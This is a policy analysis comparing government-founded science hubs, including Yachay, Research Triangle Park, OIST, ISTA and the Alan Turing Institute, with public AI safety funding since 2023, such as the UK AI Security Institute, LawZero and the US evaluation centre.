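Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, visited Taedok in 2010 and wanted something like it. His government chose a 4,500-hectare site in the Urcuquí valley, 120 kilometres north of Quito, for a university, an industrial park and a biotechnology zone. It named the project Yachay, a Kichwa word for knowledge, and planned to spend $1 billion on it by 2017 and $20 billion by 2030. The country's 13 public research institutes were to move there too, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Natural labs’ a magnet for Ecuador’s city of knowledge*.

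The project in Ecuador had little to build on, as only 8 per cent of the country's university teachers had a doctorate and the settlement nearest the site was a village. Chavez and Gaybor (2018), in *Science and technology internationalization and the emergence of peripheral techno-dreams*, found that the heads of the project had no training in science policy. Some officials had taken a ten-day course in South Korea. At a meeting in January 2013, two Korean advisers spoke in English for 40 minutes about the industrial park. The Ecuadorian official responsible then asked his assistants to translate the whole presentation.

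The university opened in March 2014, two and a half years after the first plan, with 144 students and 44 professors and researchers. Oil prices fell later that year and the government cut the budget. It spent about 40 per cent of the $1 billion, half of it borrowed from China. A week before the 2017 election, officials announced a $3 billion electric car factory at Yachay, which turned out not to exist. By 2018 five rectors had resigned, the government had replaced the whole commission that ran the university, and the industrial park was still a plan.

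In January 2023 a new president, Guillermo Lasso, ordered the closure of the Yachay City of Knowledge because of its running costs, but he kept its university, Yachay Tech, which had 1,500 students (Primicias, *Ejecutivo ordena el cierre de la Ciudad del Conocimiento Yachay*, 2023). COKI's *Universidad Yachay Tech* counts about 1,500 publications from 2013 to 2024, with about 23,000 citations. That is a respectable record for a university that had 125 professors in 2018, although many of the papers probably had co-authors elsewhere.

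Ecuador failed to build a hub but did get a working university. Chavez and Gaybor are more critical. They argue that politicians used the project as propaganda and that foreign experts lent it their names in return for public money. Their evidence includes interviews with seven insiders, and they did most of their fieldwork before 2017, when the university was very young. They also call Taedok itself an unsuccessful attempt at a Silicon Valley, whereas Leslie and Kargon consider the Korean institute arguably Terman's most successful project. Both can be right, since an institute can train excellent engineers without attracting many start-ups.

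### Research Triangle Park

North Carolina had the universities that Ecuador lacked. In the 1950s it was one of the poorest American states, and many of its science graduates left to find work. But Duke University, the University of North Carolina and North Carolina State were within about 25 miles of each other. Businessmen, academics and the governor, Luther Hodges, planned a research park on cheap land between them. Private donors gave nearly $2 million, which paid for the land and for a non-profit contract research institute that could start work before any company arrived.

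Research Triangle Park in North Carolina opened in 1959 and filled slowly until 1965, when IBM and a federal centre for environmental health chose the site. Companies and agencies there now employ tens of thousands of people.

Leslie considered the park a limited success. In the Johns Hopkins University account, he calls it a satellite because its companies had their headquarters, and developed their ideas, elsewhere. That was too harsh even in 1997, because people from the local universities had already founded the software company SAS in 1976, the drug-testing company Quintiles in 1982 and the chipmaker Cree in 1987. But SAS, the first of these, appeared 17 years after the park opened, and all three owed at least as much to the universities as to the park.

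A satellite office can still be useful to a government, but its head office may close it in a bad year, as DeepMind did with its Edmonton laboratory. LawZero's planned Berlin office will also be a branch, so Germany should care whether local universities could employ the office's researchers if LawZero left.

### New institutes in Okinawa and Austria

Japan and Austria founded institutes for basic science and gave them unusual freedom. A Japanese minister proposed the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology in 2001. Research began about four years later under Sydney Brenner, a Nobel-winning biologist, and the first doctoral students arrived in 2012. Okinawa is one of Japan's poorest prefectures and is far from the country's main universities. The institute works in English, has no departments and recruits most of its students and about half its professors from abroad. Each professor gets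 several years of core funding, so new professors can start work without first applying for grants.

The Institute of Science and Technology Austria is in Klosterneuburg, on the edge of Vienna. The physicist Anton Zeilinger had promoted the idea since 2002, but he and other early supporters withdrew in 2006 after a dispute over the site and the concept. The government continued with foreign advisers and established the institute by law that year. It opened in 2009 and had around 50 research groups ten years later. The federal government and the province of Lower Austria promised money for the first decade, with part of the federal share depending on how much the institute raised elsewhere. They have since extended their commitment to 2036.

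In the 2019 Nature Index, a ranking based on articles in selected science journals, the Austrian institute came third in the world and the Okinawan one ninth after adjustment for size. The adjustment compares an institute's articles in those journals with its total output in the natural sciences, so it favours small institutes that do little except basic research. It doesn't measure what each article cost, and Okinawa's institute receives generous public funding. Nobody knows what the same money would have produced in Kyoto or at the University of Vienna.

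These are excellent centres, but it is less clear that either has created a hub. Japan also hoped to develop Okinawa's economy, which still depends heavily on tourism and public spending. A scientist who leaves the institute usually has to leave the island. Where this is true of an AI safety institute, it would be hard to attract people whose partners also need specialised jobs. A good institute could still produce useful research for years with staff who expect to move on.

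### The Alan Turing Institute

In March 2014, the British government announced the Alan Turing Institute, the country's national institute for data science and later for AI, with £42 million over five years. Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick set it up in 2015 with a public research council, and each university contributed £5 million. The institute opened in the British Library in London, a short walk from where Google DeepMind now has its offices, so Britain did not have to attract anyone to a remote place.

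Many of the Alan Turing Institute's researchers were university staff who joined part-time. This gave the institute good people quickly, but it makes it hard to judge how much research the institute added. If a Cambridge professor spent one day a week as a Turing fellow, the institute could list her papers among its achievements even if she would have written most of them anyway. The founding universities also competed with one another for grants and staff, so they had limited reason to strengthen the institute if doing so weakened them.

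In 2023 the British government set up its AI taskforce inside a ministry, although it already had a national AI institute, the Alan Turing Institute. The data scientist Martin Goodson argued that year that the institute had contributed almost nothing to the advances behind large language models. The government's decision doesn't prove that the institute could not have done the taskforce's work, because ministers wanted direct control and very fast hiring, which a charity with several universities on its board could not easily offer.

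The institute's problems then became public. In December 2024 more than 90 employees signed a letter saying they had no confidence in its leaders, who were cutting projects and jobs. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the institute to concentrate on defence and national security and suggested that its future funding could depend on whether it did. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation that September.

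George Williamson now runs the institute. UA.News' *ATI head urges Britain to develop its own AI*, which summarises his Guardian interview, reports that his priority is national resilience. He doesn't expect Britain to match the spending of the largest AI companies and wants smaller models that start-ups can use. In October 2026 The Alan Turing Institute advertised a permanent post for a leading scientist to work on such models. The advert, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, listed a salary of £96,000 to £115,000, far less than the big AI companies pay people at that level.

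By November 2026, an academic review had found the institute on the right trajectory after its turbulent period, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026). But getting there had taken more than a decade. London had plenty of researchers and employers, but that did not settle what the institute was for or who could decide.

### Towns that nearly got a college

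These cases are a biased sample because they are famous. Journalists and historians write about triumphs and expensive failures, but rarely about an institute that does fairly good work in a medium-sized city. Standards for success also vary. The MIT Technology Review article reports no known success among hundreds of regions that had tried to build their own Silicon Valley. By that standard, Research Triangle Park is a failure, and so would be almost any AI safety hub that a government could realistically found.

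A better method is to compare places that got a new institution with places that almost did. Michael Andrews (2023) did this in *How Do Institutions of Higher Education Affect Local Invention?* by looking up how American states and founders had chosen sites for their colleges, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Often several towns were finalists, and the choice between them depended on something close to chance, such as a few votes on a committee.

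Counties that got a college went on to produce about 62 per cent more patents a year than the losing finalists. Using old yearbooks, Andrews traced only about 12 per cent of the patents in college counties to the colleges' own students and staff. Much of the rest came from other people who moved to the growing towns. This is good evidence that a new institution can increase local invention well beyond what its own staff and graduates produce.

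Some of the gain may be displacement, however. Suppose the winning and losing counties would each have had 100 patents without the college. The college adds 40 new patents in the winning county, and inventors who account for ten more move there from the losing one. The winner then has 150 and the loser 90, a gap of 67 per cent, but the two counties together have gained only 20 per cent. The comparison also covers many decades, and a college teaches many subjects to thousands of students. An AI safety institute with 60 staff would have a much smaller effect on the surrounding area.

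Christian Helmers and Henry Overman studied the Diamond synchrotron in Oxfordshire by comparing its site with a losing finalist near Manchester. They found that related research clustered close to the machine.

Soviet science cities provide another comparison, because planners often chose sites for secrecy or military reasons and cared less about whether a place would prosper. *The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies* (Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia, 2022) matches 95 science cities in Russia, most of them founded or developed for military research, with places that were similar when each city was established. Russia cut research spending drastically after 1991, so the gap between the two groups shows what survived after the state withdrew most of its support.

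The former science cities still had more highly educated residents, more jobs in research and computing, and more international patents. A hub can therefore outlast its original funding. But the Soviet state could assign graduates to jobs and restrict where people lived, and it kept paying for decades. A democratic government that offers a five-year grant has none of these advantages. Matching is weaker evidence than a comparison with losing finalists, since planners may have chosen sites for strengths that the old records don't show. Because the study compares places, it can't show whether the Soviet Union would have got more from the same scientists in Moscow.

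Smaller effects are probably more typical. In the 1990s, Switzerland turned some of its technical colleges into universities of applied sciences and tasked them with doing research with local firms. In *Regional innovation effects of applied research institutions*, Pfister, Koomen and colleagues (2021) compared regions near the new campuses with regions further away and estimated that patenting rose by about 7 to 14 per cent. The existing colleges gave the new institutions staff and buildings from the start.

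### How long it took and what helped

The cases without a comparison group can't show what causes success, but they do show how long things took and under what conditions.

| Case | Time to first researchers or students | Length of guaranteed funding | Freedom to hire | Nearest universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripps in Florida | Under three years | About ten years | High | On a university campus |
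| Terman's New Jersey plan | Never opened | None | Depended on company loans | Princeton, which was not interested |
| Yachay | Two and a half years | None that survived the fall in oil prices | Unstable, with five rectors by 2018 | None nearby |
| Research Triangle Park | About a year for the first, six for IBM | Private gifts to start with | Each employer decided | Three within about 25 miles |
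| Okinawa | About four years | Yearly budgets | High | One on the island |
| Austria | About three years after the law | Ten years, later extended | High | Several in Vienna |
| Alan Turing Institute | About two years | Five years at a time | Many staff shared with universities | Founded by five |

A new institute usually had staff at work within two to four years of the decision to create it. OPPAGA found that Scripps had 180 jobs in Florida and 22 grants worth over $13 million by June 2006, less than three years after the legislature approved the money. Scripps moved this quickly because it already had a reputation, a way of working and senior scientists willing to start the branch. Building a scientific reputation took about ten years in Austria and somewhat longer in Okinawa. In North Carolina, it took even longer for local people to found companies. An AI safety institute could be faster,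 since it needs offices and computing time more than wet laboratories, but even two years is a long time in this field.

Long-term funding seems necessary for an institute far from other employers, but it wasn't enough in Florida. Scripps and Burnham both had about ten years of support, and one left while the other became part of a university. Austria promised its next round of funding well before the first ran out, so scientists deciding whether to join in year eight could still expect a career there. If a government is going to renew funding anyway, deciding early costs no more than deciding late.

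The two institutes with the best scientific results could choose their own researchers and set their own terms. The Turing shared many of its people with universities, and Yachay changed leaders repeatedly. Both also had other troubles, so hiring rules can't explain everything. Still, the pattern fits the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which had willing donors but could not hire. A ministry founding an AI safety institute could settle pay scales, visas and the director's powers before choosing a building.

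Nearby universities gave the new hubs a second employer and a supply of students, and gave Florida a replacement when the original tenants left. Okinawa is the exception, since its institute trains its own doctoral students and gets little from the nearby university. Japan has spent heavily on that independence. South Korea's approach was cheaper. Its institute opened in the capital, recruited and trained people there, and moved to the new science town only once it was strong. A government that wants AI safety research in a region without any could do the same, although some staff would refuse to move again.

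## What governments have funded in AI safety since 2023

No public AI safety body is yet four years old, and the science institutes in Austria and Okinawa took about ten years to build a reputation. The evidence since 2023 therefore mostly concerns money, staff and politics, with little on the quality of the research. But it comes directly from AI safety, and some of it contradicts what the older cases suggest.

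### Britain's institute

The UK AI Security Institute began as a taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in initial funding. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid vaccines. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

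When Hogarth arrived in June, only one of the responsible department's approximately 1,500 civil servants was a researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its research team had more than 50 years of such experience combined. Members had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and three American organisations already in the field (Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI). The research director, Yarin Gal, kept his post at Oxford.

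By the end of October 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce's researchers had a combined 150 years of experience. The taskforce had chosen this measure to hold itself accountable, but it could raise the total by hiring people who already worked on AI safety elsewhere. Hiring someone from a safety team in Berkeley added as much as hiring an equally experienced researcher who had only worked on making AI models more capable. In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called persuading leading researchers to join the government its hardest challenge, and acknowledged that it couldn't match what companies paid.

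The taskforce became the institute in November 2023. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, counted 23 technical researchers, and by May 2024 the AI Security Institute had more than 30. It reached that size in about eleven months, including its time as a taskforce, compared with the two years assumed in the invented example of a new centre.

The institute published its first technical results that same month, about 13 months after the government announced the taskforce. The AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) covers tests of leading models' abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, and of how well their safeguards worked. Its *Fourth progress report* (2024) adds that the institute had publicly released Inspect, its software for running such tests. The institute also announced an office in San Francisco, so some British money would go to the largest hub.

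The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute would make Britain a global hub for safety research. It promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed that much public money. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) put the government's backing at £360 million.

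Salaries probably account for a fairly small part of the £360 million. Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, so 100 people on the top salary would cost £14.5 million a year before pensions and taxes. Even spread over seven years, the funding would come to about £51 million a year. Much of the rest presumably pays for computing, contractors and grants.

A pay cap also limits the problem Goolsbee found in American research spending, where extra public money partly went into higher wages. The institute can't easily bid up salaries against Google DeepMind, so it depends on people who will accept much less money for a while. The New York Times reports that many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages, and that some describe the job as a "tour of duty".

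### The autumn 2026 Budget

Britain's autumn 2026 Budget funded both an established centre and a new one. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the British technology trade body techUK, lists more than £700 million for AI, including at least £415 million for security. The UK AI Security Institute gets another £120 million. If this is in addition to the £360 million, it raises the total by a third.

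A new AI Biosecurity Lab gets £100 million. According to the government's description, reprinted in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will first use advanced AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. This work mainly uses AI to defend against disease. Under the narrow definition of AI safety, only work on dangers created by AI would count, so adding the whole £100 million to Britain's spending on AI safety would be misleading.

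The lab will also receive up to £200 million in help from AI companies. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing, credits for using its models, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Credits are worth less than the same amount of cash, because the companies set the price of their own models and the lab can't use credits to pay staff such as biologists. They may still be valuable if the lab runs many large experiments.

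The government's description does not name a site, and Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* noted in October that details of the lab's operations had yet to emerge. The lab is a new organisation, but we cannot place it in the left or right column of the four-cell table until its location is known. Even then, the column may depend on the field. Porton Down in Wiltshire, for example, has government scientists who work on dangerous diseases but no AI safety hub.

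The only security body with a named city in techUK's breakdown is a new centre for AI and cyber security in Manchester. The government also gave three regional authorities in Yorkshire £30 million to get people and firms to use AI. The package therefore includes some regional policy, but hardly any of it concerns AI safety research.

### British grants and the two new laboratories

Britain also funds projects outside the institute. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute invited researchers from universities, companies and charities to apply for up to £200,000 each. According to the UK government, a later Challenge Fund had the same limit and a total of £5 million, enough for 25 grants of the maximum size.

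The Alignment Project offers larger sums. The government launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and at launch grants could reach £1 million. That would pay five people £100,000 a year each for two years. Teams of about that size seem to work well in other sciences. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, winners can also get cloud computing from Amazon, which provides up to £5 million of it in total, and private investors may fund those who want to start a company.

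The project aims to expand the field worldwide, so it can fund a researcher in Toronto as easily as one in London. When it launched, six of its seven advisory board members worked at North American universities or non-profits, and the seventh worked at Google DeepMind. They have less reason than a British panel to favour colleagues in London or Oxford, though they may know applicants from Berkeley and Montréal better. Counting the winners by city would be a good test of whether open competitions in AI safety send most of the money to established hubs, as they have in other sciences.

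Other British money has gone more directly to universities. In November 2024 the government announced £8.22 million for a Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership that includes Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute, Queen's University Belfast and the intelligence agency GCHQ. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to lead AI security research through new national laboratory partnership* (2024) describes an initial group of ten doctoral students across five departments. Funding doctoral students is close to what Romer's argument supports, because it trains new researchers instead of competing for senior ones. The students will mostly study how to protect AI systems from attack, which overlaps with AI safety but doesn't cover all of it.

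In June 2026, Britain announced two laboratories for general AI research, funded in a way that could be useful in AI safety. The government had first planned a single laboratory, offering up to £40 million and inviting the country's AI experts to pitch ideas (*Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*). It then chose two teams and raised the total to as much as £60 million over six years (*UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*). University College London leads the first laboratory, which will develop open-source AI for widely available hardware. Oxford leads the second, which will work on new ways for AI to learn. Cambridge, Edinburgh and Imperial College London are partners, so money from an open call again went to established universities.

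UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, gives each laboratory about £8 million at first and will release the rest only after an assessment in autumn 2026. It has committed about £16 million so far and can still withhold £44 million, or 73 per cent of the maximum. This protects UKRI against a poor choice better than a six-year grant paid automatically would.

The assessment comes only a few months after the announcement, though, which is too soon for either team to have produced much research. UKRI says it wants to see early progress and robust plans, so the assessment can identify a laboratory that has failed to get organised, but not one whose ideas don't work. A second decision in the third year would be a better test of their ideas.

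Staged funding also makes recruitment harder, because a director who has received only a quarter of the money can't safely promise a six-year post. Oxford and University College London can absorb some of that risk because they have other grants and permanent departments. A new AI safety institute in a city with no other employer in the field would find that much harder, so its first funding stage would need to be long enough for recruits to justify moving there.

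### Canada and Germany

Canada opened the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. Much of its research takes place in existing organisations. CIFAR, which also runs the national AI strategy, funds academics, and the National Research Council studies questions for the government. The money can therefore reach researchers in Montréal or Toronto without a new building. The institute also contributes to the Alignment Project.

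Before the institute existed, Canada and Britain had agreed to pay for AI safety researchers to work temporarily in each other's countries (techUK, 2024). Exchanges are a cheap way to start collaborations between hubs, and evidence suggests that collaborators need to be near each other mostly at the beginning.

Canada and Germany have promised LawZero C$300 million, up to six times the Canadian AI Safety Institute's budget. LawZero (2026) gives only the joint total, not each country's share or the amount that will go on computing. If most of the money is spent on chips, it will create fewer research posts in Montréal and Berlin than one might expect from the total.

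The money mainly funds one research idea, which LawZero calls Scientist AI. Most AI companies are building systems that pursue goals and act on their own. LawZero wants to build a system that explains and predicts without goals of its own, and that could check what other systems are about to do. Such a system would be extremely useful if it works, but building it may need a large team and a lot of computing power. The Alignment Project spreads a much smaller sum over separate teams, so it would lose less if any one idea failed.

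Ministers in both countries presented the grant partly as a matter of national control. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said it would help build AI "on Canadian terms", and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, spoke of technological sovereignty. A safe system would benefit people everywhere, so these aims are about who does the work and who controls it. They help explain why the grant comes with an office in Berlin, although the same researchers might be more productive if they all worked together in Montréal.

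Germany is also founding its own AI Safety and Security Institute. If the government puts it in Berlin, LawZero's staff will have a second possible employer in the city. If the institute is in another city, the two centres probably won't form a hub.

### The United States

The US federal AI evaluation centre dates from November 2023, as does Britain's institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. When the department renamed the centre in June 2025, FedScoop reported in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* that its main role appeared largely unchanged. By November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

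That month, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* reported that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. AP put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in July, counted about $15 million for the year because it included half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. It estimated that the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of about $80 million to $90 million a year.

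The American centre lost two heads in four months. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns after four days, partly because it disliked his former employer, Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the government gave no reason. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

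Two people familiar with the American centre told Transformer in July that it was still testing models, and its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers. But OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that the British institute had found and none from the American centre. The Americans may have found problems that the companies didn't list. Still, being in the same country as the companies clearly wasn't enough, and the British institute was able to do useful tests from abroad.

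### India's hub-and-spoke plan

In January 2025 India announced an AI safety institute with a hub-and-spoke design. The hub is a central office that coordinates projects at existing universities and other organisations, and it could have just a few staff. India has strong technical universities in many cities, so this design lets the institute use people where they already live and avoids a fight over which city gets it.

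The design suits research that a professor can do in her own laboratory, such as testing models in Indian languages, but is less suited to urgent tests of unreleased models. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the British institute already had access and published findings six days later. A central office would struggle to work that quickly if it first had to find a university, sign a contract and set up secure access there. India could keep a small testing team at the centre and give the slower research to universities.

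The Alan Turing Institute also used part-time university staff, which made it hard to tell which work the institute had added. India's institute will have the same difficulty if universities relabel projects they were already doing. An advantage of this arrangement is that researchers would keep their university posts if a central office closed.

Other countries have chosen single institutes. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, visited Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year. But much work remains after an institute opens. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for work that includes reporting AI incidents.

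### How quickly the money produced something

The cases fill most of the four-cell table, though some of them don't fit neatly.

| Funding | Organisation | Place | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute in 2023 | New | Established, London | £100 million to start with |
| UK AI Security Institute in 2026 | Existing | Established, London | £120 million more |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | New | Not announced by October 2026 | £100 million, plus company credits |
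| Two general AI laboratories | New, led by existing universities | Established, London and Oxford | Up to £60 million |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | New, works through existing ones | Mostly established | C$50 million over five years |
| LawZero in Montréal | Existing | Established | Up to C$300 million, shared with Berlin |
| LawZero in Berlin | Existing | Few AI safety researchers | Part of the same sum |
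| US federal AI evaluation centre | New | Washington area, mostly policy researchers | About $10 million a year |
| India's institute | New office, existing universities | Many cities | Varies by project |

Nobody has yet used a large public grant to create an AI safety organisation in a place with no relevant researchers and shown what it achieved. Australia's centre might become such a case, but the proposed African AI Safety Institute would be a clearer one.

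The British taskforce had researchers at work within about five months of its announcement, whereas the new institutes in older sciences usually needed two to four years. It needed no laboratory benches, and it started inside a department that already had offices and a payroll. It also had Oxford and Google DeepMind nearby, much as LawZero had Mila. A government that values speed should therefore probably care more about whether the surrounding hub is well established than whether the institute is.

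The taskforce had other advantages that a second country might not be able to copy. Its director had run the prime minister's domestic private office and knew how to get things done in government. The leading AI companies had promised access to their models. The taskforce was also recruiting in the months after ChatGPT drew wide attention to AI safety. On a trip to the Bay Area, Hogarth found that researchers had been telling their friends to join. By 2026 many more governments and companies were competing for the same people.

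### How much would have happened anyway

No case has a comparison group, because no similar city narrowly lost the British institute, LawZero or the American centre. The British and American institutes opened in the same month to do similar work, but they differ in budget, pay, politics and location, and two cases can't show which of these differences mattered. Only the grant competitions could provide a proper comparison, between the applicants they fund and those they reject.

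Testing that needs state secrets is the work least likely to have happened without public money. The British government argued in the institute's founding paper that only governments can run tests related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A charity could pay someone to ask a model about nerve agents, but it would struggle to check the answers against classified research. The government also said that the institute would concentrate on research that universities and companies couldn't or didn't do. This is a sensible rule, though the institute also studies persuasion and the control of AI systems, which others study too.

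It is less certain how much LawZero's grant added to total AI safety funding. Before the two governments funded it, LawZero had already raised money from donors including the Gates Foundation, Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute and the chipmaker NVIDIA. These donors probably would not have supplied the full C$300 million, but they might have supplied part of it, and nobody knows whether they will now give that part to other AI safety work.

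The Alignment Project has a similar problem, since Anthropic, Amazon and Schmidt Sciences all support it and might have funded alignment research without it. The project may still have added something by combining the money in one competition, so that researchers don't have to apply to each funder separately. It also attracted partners after it began, and its funding rose from £15 million to £27 million in about seven months.

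The British taskforce probably displaced the most existing safety work at the start, when it recruited from Redwood Research and other safety organisations. Later recruits came from more varied backgrounds. Chris Summerfield, who joined in 2024 to lead research on AI's effects on society, was a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. If recruits like him would otherwise have done ordinary software work, AI safety gained researchers it would not have had. Only a survey of recruits could show how many were in that position.

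### Independence

The British institute depends on companies for access. It has no power to regulate them, and its researchers aren't told how companies train their leading models. It also shares many findings only with certain companies and government agencies. It has good reason to do this, since publishing how to break a safeguard would help criminals, but it means outsiders can't check whether the institute goes easy on a company whose cooperation it needs.

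Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his shares after joining the taskforce. Matt Clifford, who was vice-chair of its advisory board and later advised the prime minister on AI, now leads international affairs at Anthropic. Reid (2026) reports in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* that Clifford welcomed the AI Biosecurity Lab in that role. None of this shows that anyone acted improperly. A government could still require a waiting period before officials join a company they have dealt with, although a long one would put off people who only want to serve for two years.

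The AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit, which should let it hire more freely than a ministry. But it will depend on OpenAI and Anthropic if it builds its tools around their models and its credits for using them then run out. The government could reduce that risk by requiring the lab's software to work with models from several companies.

In the United States the greater worry has been political pressure. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre could get both a larger budget and less freedom to publish.

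Even some of the companies want a stronger centre, and OpenAI asked policymakers to give it more money and support. A company may prefer one competent federal tester to fifty state ones, or may believe that outsiders should check its work. Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society was wary of the centre's relationship with industry. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), she argued that the centre had moved away from working with universities and civil society when the government made it the industry's main contact point.

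### Surviving a change of government

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the British institute, and the Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept it. Labour renamed it and, as the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* describes, added a team on criminal misuse. The 2026 Budget then gave it more money. Its focus on national security probably helped it keep government support, because few politicians want to cut work on biological weapons.

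The American centre is also still open and staffed, but it has lost much of what made it useful to others. Researchers elsewhere can't build on tests they never see, and good scientists may hesitate to join an organisation whose last two heads left within months. The lack of a permanent director doesn't fully explain the centre's problems, since the British institute had only an interim director in May 2026 and was working well. The American centre also had much less money, and its government was ready to stop publication.

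Members of Congress have tried to protect the centre by writing it into law. In June 2026, a House committee considered a bill that would do this and raise the centre's funding to $20 million a year. A broader draft would authorise $100 million. A law would make it harder for one administration to abolish the centre, but would not by itself stop a minister from choosing a weak director or delaying a report. The law would also need to specify who appoints the director and when the centre must publish.

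LawZero and the AI Biosecurity Lab are outside government, which makes them harder for a minister to reorganise, but they are still exposed to spending cuts. Two governments fund LawZero, so one could keep paying if the other lost interest. However, if a contract let either government withdraw when the other did, one government's withdrawal could lead to the loss of both sources of funding.
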